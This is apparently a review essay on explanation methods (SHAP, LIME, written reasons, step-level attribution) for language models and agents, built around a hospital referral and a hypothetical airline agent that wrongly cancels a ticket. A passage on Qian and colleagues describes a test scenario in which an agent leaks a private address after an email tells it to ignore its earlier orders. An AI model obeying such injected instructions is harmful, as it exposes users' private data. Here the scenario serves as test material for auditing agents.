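For the referral, suppose the hospital scores whole sentences, deletes the absent ones and uses the probability that the model recommends urgent care. The sentence about her job never changes that probability, which leaves four values to consider:

| Medical sentences present | Probability of recommending urgent care |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Back pain | 20% |
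| Weak legs | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

The back pain adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is 25. The weak legs add 40 or 70 points, so their score is 55. The job scores 0. The scores add up to 80 points, which is the rise in probability from 10% to 90%.

This helps the nurse see that the recommendation depends mostly on the weak legs, so she might phone the family doctor to ask whether anyone has examined them. She can also see that the patient's job made no difference. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which studies financial text, is similarly positive about SHAP with a fixed baseline and calls it a reliable way to interpret such scores. It also recommends grouping features to reduce computation.

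Suppose that a scan yesterday found nothing pressing on the patient's nerves, but the doctor left the result out of the letter. None of the altered prompts mentions the scan, so it can't get a score. The model may even have treated the omission as evidence that nobody had done a scan, and the chart has no bar for that. If the nurse adds the result and reruns the model, the probability might fall to 30%, but she has to know about the scan first. A checklist of what a referral should contain would be more likely than the chart to reveal the gap.

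The scores don't show whether the summary is accurate, either. If the summary mentions a numb foot that isn't in the letter, the letter's sentence about weak legs may get a high score because it led the model to add that claim, so the nurse still has to compare the summary with the letter.

Longer referrals make the scores less dependable. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), tested four methods of highlighting text on five models. Some tests gave a model two passages that supported different answers, so its answer showed which passage it had used. All four methods were biased by where information appeared in the text and sensitive to the text's length.

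### The model's own reasons

The nurse could instead ask the model why it recommended urgent care. The model might write that back pain with new weakness in both legs can mean pressure on the spinal nerves. This answer is easier to read than three bars, and it explains why the two symptoms matter together.

The reasons a model gives may not be what drove its recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes its reasons by the same process as its answers, with no special access to how it reached them. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. One common test is to insert a detail that changes the output and see whether the reasons mention it. If adding "her family wants a quick appointment" turns a routine recommendation into an urgent one, and the model cites only symptoms, its reasons are incomplete. No single test is conclusive, though. Sun trained models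 to do better on particular measures of faithfulness and found that the gains often didn't carry over to other measures.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared written reasons with attribution scores directly. They gave a judge, itself a language model, a passage, a question and another model's answer. The judge then predicted how that model would answer a different question about the passage, with or without an explanation of the original answer. The test covered three models and 1,204 pairs of questions:

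| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

So stating plainly which sentence mattered most worked better than giving reasons written afterwards, and more fluent wording did not help. This supports scoring sentences rather than words.

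Reasoning written before the answer came out ahead, but this result is harder to interpret. One model's reasoning improved predictions about that model by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit probably came from help with the passage rather than from information about how that model works. The judge was also not a person, and predicting a model's answers is a different task from catching its mistakes.

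### A fact-checking experiment with people

Sun's thesis and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) both report an experiment on whether written explanations help people decide when to use a model's output. The researchers recruited 208 people online and showed each of them eight claims, with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

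One group saw reasons for the verdict. A second group saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, which the model generated after a separate method had identified influential passages that agreed or conflicted. The control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
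| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. The three groups used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one 69%, 68% and 70% of the time. People in the two groups with explanations rated them as more helpful than the control group rated its restatement, and they were much less likely to open all the documents.

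Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Some said that comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the model's logic. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence supports more critical assessment of AI output. That is plausible, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much difference they made. It also used only eight claims, included no professional fact-checkers, and did not test SHAP or LIME charts.

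Even so, it suggests giving the nurse the original letter and the patient's records alongside the summary, whatever explanation she sees. She might also find the missing scan in the records.

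## Why does explaining each step not explain a chain of agent actions?

The nurse has one recommendation to review, and the model's only input is one letter. Suppose the hospital also lets the model look up scans, book appointments and write to patients. The model is then part of an agent, and each action the agent takes changes its next input. A SHAP or LIME chart for any one output doesn't show how the earlier outputs led to it.

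### From one output to a trajectory

Chaduvula and colleagues define the change formally. A model that makes a single prediction computes y = f(x), and SHAP and LIME explain one y by varying one x. An agent produces a trajectory:

$$s_0 \to a_0 \to o_0 \to s_1 \to \cdots \to s_T$$

Here s_t is the agent's state at step t, a_t is the action it takes, and o_t is the observation that comes back, such as a search result. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines the state as everything the model reads before choosing, which means its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full history of messages. If the agent keeps that whole history, then

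$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The policy π gives the probability of each possible action in a given state. The second equation shows how an agent differs from the fraud model. The fraud model's input describes a payment, which a reviewer can check against the customer's records. From the second step on, an agent's input includes its own earlier work, including any mistakes.

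Whether a run succeeds also depends on all of its steps. If an agent takes twenty steps, each correct 98% of the time independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the result, only about 67% of runs succeed. A reviewer who checked a random step would still find it correct 98% of the time.

A feature may drive an agent's action without affecting the outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that turns right because a road sign points right. The sign gets credit for the turn, but its score for the result of the journey is zero because both roads from the junction are equally long.

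### A faithful explanation of a wrongful cancellation

In a hypothetical example, a customer asks an airline's AI agent for cancellations to cancel her flight if she can get her money back.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | A Basic fare, $640 |
| 2 | Reads the fare rules | Notes that the ticket is refundable |
| 3 | Checks the departure time | The flight leaves in nine days |
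| 4 | Works out the refund | $640 |
| 5 | Promises her $640 and asks her to confirm | She confirms |
| 6 | Cancels the ticket | She loses the flight and the money |

The airline's rules allow refunds on Flex fares but not on Basic fares. At step 2, the agent applied the Flex rule to a Basic ticket.

Suppose a reviewer must approve step 6 before it takes effect, and sees SHAP scores for the pieces of text in the agent's input. The agent almost always cancels if the input includes both the note about the refund and the customer's confirmation, and almost never otherwise. The note and the confirmation therefore get about 50 points each, and the departure time gets none.

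This explanation is faithful, and it is reassuring because a careful employee would also cite a refundable ticket and a confirmed request as reasons for cancelling. But the error occurred four steps earlier, and the chart for step 6 doesn't show whether the note is true.

The customer confirmed because the agent had promised her $640, and the agent promised $640 because of the note. Both the note and her confirmation go back to one misreading, but the chart scores them separately, which makes the confirmation look like a second, independent reason.

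A chart for step 2 would be more useful because it would probably highlight the line about Flex fares, and a reviewer who compared that line with the booking would catch the mistake. The step 6 chart also gives a useful clue, since it highlights the note. But a reviewer who finds the note reassuring has little reason to open another chart, and a twenty-step run would have twenty charts.

The reviewer also cannot add the charts up, because each one explains a different probability. SHAP scores at step 2 divide the probability of writing the note among the inputs, and those at step 6 divide the probability of cancelling. Twenty charts have twenty separate totals, none of which is the outcome of the run. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse version, in which one component's explanation highlights pixels, another's gives weights to words and a third's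 is a log of actions, so the explanations have no common scale.

Zhu and colleagues also describe how a mistake in perception may limit an agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool after four steps and cause a visible failure only after seven. Chaduvula and colleagues call this pattern "slow failure" because the early steps look reasonable while the inconsistencies build up. In a fast failure, one wrong choice immediately makes success impossible, so explaining that single step might be enough.

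### Scoring whole steps means running the agent again

A reviewer could instead treat each step as a player in Shapley's game and ask how much it contributed to the wrongful cancellation. That requires knowing what would have happened without that step.

Deleting step 5 from the log does not answer this, because the log would then show a customer confirming a refund that nobody had mentioned. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects removal because it puts the agent in situations unlike any it normally meets. The alternative is to change the step and have the agent make all its later choices again.

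Shah's method does this by redrawing a step, which means keeping everything before it unchanged, having the same agent choose the step again, and running the rest of the task many times. Suppose the airline's agent misreads the fare rules on 30% of runs and its other steps always come out the same way. Redrawing step 2, where it misread the rules, cuts the rate of wrongful cancellations from 100% to 30%. But redrawing step 1 has the same effect because the agent then reads the rules again, so the harmless first step looks as important as the one that went wrong.

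| Step redrawn | Wrongful cancellations if later choices are random again | If later choices reuse the recorded randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (booking) | 30% | 100% |
| 2 (fare rules) | 30% | 30% |
| 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 100% | 100% |

Shah's solution is to pick the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. This works here, where it picks step 2, but it is fragile. Suppose the agent also hands 5% of cancellations to a colleague at step 6. Redrawing step 6 would then correct the outcome in 5% of runs, and with enough runs to detect that difference, the rule would pick the cancellation at step 6 instead of the misreading at step 2.

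Mahale's solution, shown in the right-hand column, is to have the later steps reuse the random draws of the original run, which correctly gives step 1 no effect. Shah considers this hard to do once the agent's text has changed. Mahale also shows that the method can miss the decisive step. In a simulated chain of four steps, that step's effect is exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out.

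Mahale also compared the two approaches on 60 simulated runs of that chain. Shah's rule selected the final tool call in every run, while Mahale's approach found the largest effect at an earlier retrieval step in 52 of them. Mahale does not consider either result a mistake. Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable, and Mahale's approach identifies which step's own action made the difference. An airline might use the first to decide where to put a safety check and the second to decide what to repair.

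### Side effects, chance and a million coalitions

A firm can rerun the fraud model in a fraction of a second without side effects, but rerunning the airline's agent could cancel another ticket, send the customer a second message or pay out money. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and don't cover real ones with side effects. A firm can build simulations too, but they must respond to requests that the original run never made. Someone also has to simulate the customer. The scores depend on whether she would have kept the ticket if the agent had told her it was non-refundable, or cancelled anyway because she was ill, and the log doesn't record what she would have done.

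Agents also vary by chance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeated 50 tasks, results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. One model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of those every time. An agent may also reach the same result by different routes, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats as a separate kind of inconsistency because it complicates audits. Turning down the model's randomness setting does not fully remove the variation. Shah notes that models on shared servers can still give different answers, partly because of rounding and how many requests the server handles together.

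The value of a coalition of steps is a failure rate, and estimating it to within ten percentage points can take about 100 runs. Unlike Naudot and colleagues, Shah does not reuse one stored value per coalition, because that would make the scores look more certain than they are.

Twenty steps form 1,048,576 coalitions. At a minute per run, one after another, trying each coalition once would take about two years, and trying each 100 times would take about 200. Sampling reduces this, as it does for features, but each sampled coalition still needs its own set of runs. In one feasible example, *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the 9 to 11 blocks of written instructions in each of three agent "skills", using between 512 and 2,048 versions of each skill and three test tasks per version. That is easier than scoring the steps of a run, because the list of instructions stays the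 same from one run to the next. If the airline's agent skips the fare rules, it might finish in four steps or in nine, and there may be no step 6 to compare.

Most coalitions of steps also make no sense. An agent can't pay a bill from an account it has not found. If every step needs all the steps before it, a coalition makes sense only if it takes the steps in order from the first without skipping any. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 coalitions do, but someone still has to assign a value to all the others.

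### Three necessary steps get a third each

Suppose the airline could complete all those runs and had assigned a value to every coalition. To keep the example small, take only three steps, which are finding the booking, reading the rules and cancelling the ticket. The wrongful cancellation needed all three. There was nothing to cancel without the booking, the agent would not have gone ahead without the note, and the ticket would still be valid if the agent had not cancelled it. So the value function is 1 for all three steps together and 0 for any smaller set.

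The step that joins last adds 1, and the other two add nothing. Each step comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of one third.

Suppose instead that the agent reads the rules correctly but finds the wrong customer's booking, which happens to be refundable. All three steps are still necessary for the wrongful cancellation, so each still gets a third. The scores depend on which sets of steps produce the outcome, not on how well the agent carried out each step. With twenty necessary steps, each would get 5%, including the one the agent got wrong.

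Zhu and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that SHAP cannot meaningfully assign credit in agents. They write that SHAP assumes "features are substitutable" and that every coalition can be meaningfully evaluated. But the parts of an agent complement each other, and most coalitions of them are either undefined or certain to fail.

The claim about substitutes seems wrong. Shapley's formula needs a number for each coalition but doesn't require that one player can replace another. The unfamiliar device and the large amount in the fraud model are complements too, and SHAP splits their joint 48 points between them. Beechey and colleagues state that they don't need the common assumption that merging two coalitions never reduces their total value.

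Shapley values also work when some coalitions are certain to fail. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a parliament has three parties with 49, 49 and 2 seats, and a vote needs a majority. No party can pass anything alone, but any two can, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

Zhu and colleagues think Shapley values break down when parts are complementary, but complementarity is why Shah recommends them for failures that need two bad steps. Examining one step at a time can make each look fully responsible if the other stays bad, or make both look irrelevant if the other is likely to come out right. The Shapley value gives each step half the responsibility.

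Zhu and colleagues have a stronger argument about undefined coalitions, since nobody can say what a planning component would do with no input. But this is the familiar problem of choosing a substitute for something missing, and resampling a step is one way to solve it.

A stronger objection is that an equal split does not tell reviewers which step was done badly, which is what they want to know when deciding whether to allow a cancellation or investigating one afterwards. *SkillShapley* concedes a related problem with its own scores, where a large value in workflows like an assembly line may reflect "structural necessity rather than step usefulness".

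A different value function can break the tie:

| What replaces an absent step | Finding the booking | Reading the rules | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| A fresh choice by the agent, which misreads the rules on 30% of runs | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A fresh choice by the agent, which misreads them every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct conduct, if step 6 may rely on the note | 0 | 1 | 0 |
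| Correct conduct, if step 6 should recheck the fare | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Redrawing the agent's action reveals a misreading only if the misreading happened by chance. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the redrawn action is the same and every step scores zero, even though a consistent mistake is worse. Mahale warns about this case and advises checking how often the redrawn action differs from the original. If it never differs, a score of zero means the step's influence is unmeasured.

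Comparing each step with correct conduct comes closest to what the reviewer wants. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use a value function of this kind to divide blame among several decision-makers who share a task. The function measures how much better the result would have been if some of them had acted as well as possible. For the airline, though, someone must first decide whether an agent should recheck the fare before an irreversible action, and that decision determines whether the last step gets half the blame or none. Calculating the scores requires knowing what the agent should have done at each step, so the reviewer has to do the hard part first.

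Triantafyllou and colleagues show that even under this value function, a decision-maker who changes to a better course of action, while the others carry on as before, can end up with more blame. This can happen when the change improves the present result but rules out an even better one that the group could have reached together.

### What attribution at a single step can still do

Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) propose adapting SHAP and LIME to agents in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems. A feature would be part of an agent's context or a signal from another agent, and the scores would show what most influenced that agent's decision. This is reasonable for one decision, as in the step 6 chart. But they also say that shared memory and separate contexts limit both methods, and that SHAP scores are difficult to combine across agents that have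 seen different things.

Chaduvula and colleagues say that SHAP or LIME at a single step "can be informative" if the reviewer also sees the agent's state and the actions available to it, and if there is some way to combine the explanations of separate steps into an account of the run.

Meeting the first two conditions would improve the airline's screen a lot. Suppose the screen showed that the agent could have rechecked the fare at step 6, and explained why it cancelled *instead of* rechecking. The note would get a high score again, but now as the reason the agent skipped a safer option. If the screen also put the booking record next to the note, the record would expose the error, because the reviewer would see "refundable" beside "Basic fare". The scores would still help the reviewer find the line to check, since the state of a long run can fill many pages.

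Combining explanations across steps is harder. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, avoid rerunning the agent by revealing the recorded history to the model one piece at a time. Each piece C_i gets a score for how much it raises the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

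The method then scores the sentences within the most influential pieces. It doesn't cancel any tickets, and the first stage needs only about twenty calculations for a history of twenty pieces. However, the method requires a model whose probabilities are accessible.

Its weakness is that it considers events only in the order they happened. In the airline run, a cancellation is still unlikely after the note alone, and the customer's confirmation then makes it almost certain. The confirmation would get nearly all the credit and the note almost none, whereas SHAP would split the credit evenly between them. A reviewer who followed the highest score would end up further from the error.

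Qian and colleagues make a good case for explaining actions even when nothing has visibly failed. In one of their examples, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent immediately issues a refund. The customer may be delighted, and a search for errors would find none. But attribution traces the refund to the agent's memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings, which the company would want to know.

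One action can also have several explanations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the reservation number comes from her original request. A single ranking of the history mixes these sources together. The paper's method therefore takes a question in plain English, such as which policy governed the action. It then looks for the step where the answer first entered the run and the steps that carried it forward.

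This is close to the missing way of combining steps, but it traces connections in the visible record and does not establish what inside the model caused the action. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) says that methods that look inside the model and can attribute a failure across several steps "remain scarce".

Asking which policy allowed the wrongful cancellation should lead the reviewer from step 6 back to step 2 and the line about Flex fares. The reviewer would then have the right page of the rules, but would still have to check it against the ticket.

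## What happened when attribution was tried on agents?

Attribution methods have done fairly well at finding which tools or passages an agent relied on, but poorly at finding the step where it went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues made the most explicit comparison between SHAP and reading an agent's trace. Their experiment is less conclusive than it seems, because SHAP's input did not include the agent's steps.

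### Job adverts and airline bookings

Chaduvula and colleagues began with a task that suits attribution, using two models to sort online job adverts into IT jobs and other jobs. The words that influenced the models made sense, with "software" pushing adverts towards IT and "accounting" pushing them away. The researchers then measured how much the ranking of influential words changed when they altered the inputs. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network, so the explanations were fairly stable, at least for the simpler model. Stability doesn't show that the explanations were right, though, since a method that returned the same list of words for every advert would also score 1.

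The researchers then ran an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini model on the 50 tasks of TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which agents search for, change and cancel bookings. Another language model, GPT-5, reviewed the trace of each run and marked whether the agent had violated each of six rules, without access to the benchmark's verdict on whether the run had succeeded. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six marks and used SHAP to explain that regression. The last column below gives the average size of each mark's SHAP score, ignoring its sign.

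| What the agent should do | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Average size of SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in line with the request (intent alignment) | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| Keep a consistent record of the situation (state tracking) | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Make valid tool calls | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Choose suitable tools | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Notice errors and recover | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
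| Stick to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

State tracking has the largest gap between failed and successful runs. Runs with a state-tracking violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. The difference is 36 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports in relative terms, saying that a violation reduces the probability of success by 49%.

These numbers come from only 50 runs, and the paper is inconsistent about how many of them failed. The percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes (10 of 19 is 52.6%, and 6 of 31 is 19.4%), but another table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Depending on which three successes should be counted as failures, the state-tracking gap could be anywhere from 24 to 48 points instead of 33. With 19 failures and 31 successes, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if state tracking had nothing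 to do with success. That would be reasonable evidence if state tracking were a single rule chosen in advance, but it's weaker because state tracking is the most striking of six rules.

A second benchmark, AssistantBench, had 33 web-research tasks, and the agent succeeded on only two. The judge marked a bad choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, so the paper calls such choices hard blockers. But if those 15 marks had been assigned to the 33 runs at random, there would have been a 29% chance that neither success was marked.

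### SHAP explained the judge's marks

SHAP's scores in this experiment describe the logistic regression, so they explain how the six marks predict success, not why o4-mini chose any of its actions. They also couldn't have located a mistake within a run, because a mark of "state tracking violated" doesn't include the step where the violation happened.

For a single run, the scores add very little to the marks. Because the regression is linear, every run with a state-tracking violation gets the same state-tracking score, whether the agent lost track at the second step or the ninth, and whether or not the mistake spoiled the result.

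The ranking is also easy to misread. A mark's average SHAP size depends on its coefficient and on how evenly the mark divides the runs:

$$\text{average size} = 2p(1-p)\,|w|$$

Here w is the coefficient and p is the share of runs with the violation. The judge marked intent alignment as violated in 25 of the 50 runs and state tracking in 16. If SHAP's baseline was the average of all 50 runs, the published scores imply coefficients of about 0.95 for intent alignment and 0.97 for state tracking. So intent alignment ranked first because its violations split the runs more evenly, even though the regression gave state tracking slightly more weight.

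Invalid tool calls rank third, yet they were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Someone who saw only the ranking would probably conclude that they were a leading cause of failure. Chaduvula and colleagues plausibly suggest that invalid calls are often minor and recoverable, and that agents that make them may be attempting more complex tool use.

The paper concludes that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, while judging traces against rules consistently locates them. The first claim is plausible because explanations of separate steps are hard to combine, but the experiment didn't test it. SHAP and LIME were never applied to the agent's individual choices, and the judge had the full trace while SHAP had only six yes-or-no marks derived from it.

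The evidence for the second claim is also indirect. The paper measures how the judge's marks relate to success, not whether the judge found the right mistake, and it reports no comparison with human marks. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge introduces subjectivity and that their conclusions are mainly correlational. They also disclose on their project page that they compressed the traces before applying SHAP.

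The experiment does support a modest use for developers, who could apply SHAP to many runs to see which kinds of violation predict failure. With only six marks, though, the table of percentages already gives most of that information and also shows the direction of each effect.

### Which tools mattered to an answer

AgentSHAP, which Horovicz published in December 2025, does run the agent itself. The players in Shapley's game are the tools available to the agent, such as a calculator or a stock-price service. The method works as follows:

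1. Run the agent with all its tools and save the answer.
2. Run it again with each tool removed in turn.
3. Run it with a random sample of other subsets of the tools.
4. Compare each new answer with the saved one. A separate model turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the similarity of the lists is the value of that coalition.
5. Estimate each tool's Shapley value from these similarities.

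With eight tools and half of the remaining subsets sampled, this takes about 130 runs, compared with 256 to test every subset. That is too slow for a reviewer waiting to approve an action, but acceptable for someone deciding which tools an agent should have.

Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with executable tools. The questions involved arithmetic, share prices or Wikipedia lookups.

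| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis three times on nine questions, with three tools | Average similarity of 0.945 between the sets of scores; the expected tool came first every time |
| Remove the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tool | Similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 or 0.05 |
| Add four irrelevant tools to three core tools | The expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07; the expected tool came first on six of seven questions |
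| Ask questions from three fields, with six tools | The expected tool came first 86% of the time |

The irrelevant-tool test is the most convincing, because a method that assigned scores at random would fail it. The removal test is close to circular, since the scores are built from the same drops in similarity that the test measures. The repeatability test was easy, because three tools have only eight subsets and the method tries most of them. Since most of these questions need one obvious tool, a log of which tools the agent called might have worked as well. Horovicz reasonably argues that an agent may call a tool often without the tool contributing much, but the tests don't compare the scores with such a log.

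The larger problem for a reviewer is that AgentSHAP measures similarity to the agent's original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. For example, the airline agent misread the fare rules and told a customer that her Basic ticket was refundable. Suppose its tools are a booking search, the fare rules and a flight-status service. Suppose also that the answer's similarity to the original is 1 with both the booking search and the fare rules, 0.3 with only one of them, and 0.2 with neither, whether or not flight status is available. AgentSHAP then gives the booking search and the fare rules 0.4 each, and flight status 0.

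If the agent had read the rules correctly and told her that the ticket was not refundable, the same pattern of similarities would give the same three scores. The chart shows that the answer depended on the rules, but not whether the agent understood them. Horovicz also notes that the method ignores the order of the calls, doesn't measure how tools work in combination, and covers only one question and answer at a time. So a developer can use it to find which tools an agent could do without, but not to identify the mistaken call in a sequence.

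A later method, described in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), has a similar purpose. It removes one tool at a time and measures how much less likely the agent's own answer becomes. The method is easy to use because it needs no labels of right and wrong answers, but without them, a tool that reliably led the agent to the same wrong answer would also score well.

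### Separating an action from its consequences

Research on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, comes closer to what the reviewer needs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) introduced a way to score features for their effect on how well the agent performs, as well as on what it does. Beechey and colleagues developed this into a framework for explaining separately how each feature affects the choice of action, the reward that follows, and a prediction of that reward.

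Each question needs its own value function. For an action a in state s, when the agent knows only the features in coalition C, the first two are

$$v_{\text{action}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{reward}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G \,\big|\, S = s\bigr]$$

The first is the average probability of the action over the states the agent visits that share the known features. In the second, G is the total reward from this point on. The agent follows a modified policy μ, which uses only the features in C whenever the agent is in this state and is unchanged everywhere else. Any change in the reward must therefore come from which features the agent could use in this state.

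In the self-driving example, the first road sign affected which way the car turned but not the outcome of the journey. At the next junction, one turn reaches the destination, for a reward of 9, and the other leaves the map, for a reward of −1. A car that follows the sign expects a reward of 9. Without the sign's direction, it guesses and expects the average, 4. If the car ignores the distance on the sign, the direction's score for the reward is therefore the difference, 5.

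Predictions need separate treatment because a feature can matter to the result without helping anyone forecast it. Beechey and colleagues show this with a game of noughts and crosses in which the agent has to block an opponent who has two in a row. The opponent's two squares get the highest scores for the result, since an agent that overlooked them could lose. But both sides play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw. No square helps to predict the result, so all the prediction scores are zero.

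Scoring the outcome instead of the action would change the chart a lot for the wrongful cancellation. The false note about the refund and the customer's confirmation each score about +½ for the action. Suppose the outcome is worth 0 if the agent wrongly cancels and 1 if it doesn't. The outcome is 0 with both texts present and 1 with either missing, so each text scores −½. A negative score is much more useful to a reviewer than a reassuring positive one. But someone has to assign the value of 0 first, and a reviewer who already knows that the cancellation is wrong can reject it without the chart.

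Another limit of the framework is that explanations of single states don't combine neatly into an explanation of the agent. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's scores for a given action always average zero over all the states the agent visits. For example, if a car turns right at one junction and left at another, the sign's direction might score +0.25 for turning right at the first and −0.25 at the second. Averages of the reward scores need not be zero, but Beechey and colleagues leave open what they would mean.

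The scores are also hard to interpret, even for experts. In their 2023 paper, the three researchers accidentally swapped the scores of two location features in a taxi game. They discussed the swapped scores without noticing the mistake, focusing on a few of the coalitions that go into a Shapley value, and corrected it in their 2025 paper.

The scores can be computed exactly only for small problems, and a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states was near the limit. The strongest result on scaling up is in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where Beechey and Şimşek trained neural networks to predict the scores. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the average squared error was below 0.01, which means a typical error below 0.1. They then used versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which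 has at least 280 billion states. The network that predicts the scores needed between about 710,000 and 780,000 training updates for each of these versions, so the number of updates hardly grew with the size of the game.

Nobody can check how accurate the scores are for the larger games, because the exact values are infeasible to compute. Stable training shows only that the network has learned to match another network's approximations. In one example the scores looked sensible, with no credit for the unused rows of the board, but Beechey and Şimşek warn against reading too much into it. They have not tested whether the explanations help people, and states that vary continuously remain difficult to handle.

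These methods would be even harder to transfer to agents built on language models. The Mastermind agent has a fixed list of features and returns to the same states over many games. A customer-service agent's state, by contrast, is its entire conversation so far, which may never recur, so there is little basis for averaging over similar states.

### Tests on agents' own histories

Some researchers have tested attribution on the steps of an agent's run. Shah began with simulated runs in which the right answer was known. In one simulation, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. Each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so the run failed 9% of the time. Holding both bad steps fixed raised the failure rate to 100%, so each should get half of the 0.91 difference, or 0.455. The method returned 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and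 approximately 0 for the third. This shows that sampling can recover Shapley values from random runs, but the simulation had no language model, tools or customers.

Qian and colleagues tested an attribution method on the language model Llama-3.1-70B in eight scenarios they had constructed. In one, the agent leaked a private address after reading an email that contained an instruction to ignore its earlier orders. The method correctly singled out the email, then the sentence containing the instruction. In another, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

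Five people also marked the sentences most likely to have driven each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. Their method ranked one of these sentences first 94% of the time, and two simpler methods each did so 81% of the time. One of the simpler methods removes a single sentence at a time. The other, ContextCite, is similar to LIME: it removes random pieces and fits a linear surrogate to the resulting changes. The percentages would fit 15 and 13 correct out of 16 passages, so the difference is weak evidence that their method is better. The test was also fairly easy, because each method only had to find the right sentence within a passage already known to matter.

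In the largest direct test so far, from September 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 1,396 questions about agents' actions in simulated customer service and in tests involving malicious instructions. A question might be which policy governed a cancellation or where a booking number came from. GPT-5.6 proposed the step where each answer first appeared in the run, and people checked its proposals. The main comparison used 1,041 of the questions, with histories of roughly 40 pieces, so a random guess would rarely be right.

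| Method | Right source ranked first |
|---|---|
| Reveal the history one piece at a time | 0.1% to 26% |
| Remove one piece at a time | 32% to 45% |
| ContextCite | 37% to 42% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, with one small model | 38% to 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked directly | 60.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, with three small models | 64.5% |

The ranges cover the three small language models that computed the scores. The method in the first row appears to use the same idea as the first stage of Qian and colleagues' approach. Its poor results are consistent with that approach's bias towards late events, since the source of a decision usually comes well before the final confirmation.

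The table is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were never given the question and may have found a source the auditor wasn't asking about. Liu and colleagues' own method also did much worse when they made its questions vague. The commercial models in the comparison were well behind the best available by then, so a newer model might beat all of these methods.

It's also doubtful that the scores describe the agent's actual reasons. The small models had no access to the model that acted. Those that better matched the agent's choices were not consistently better at finding sources, and some small models were better at it than the acting model. This suggests that the methods mostly detect connections in the text that any competent reader could follow, which is still useful for an audit.

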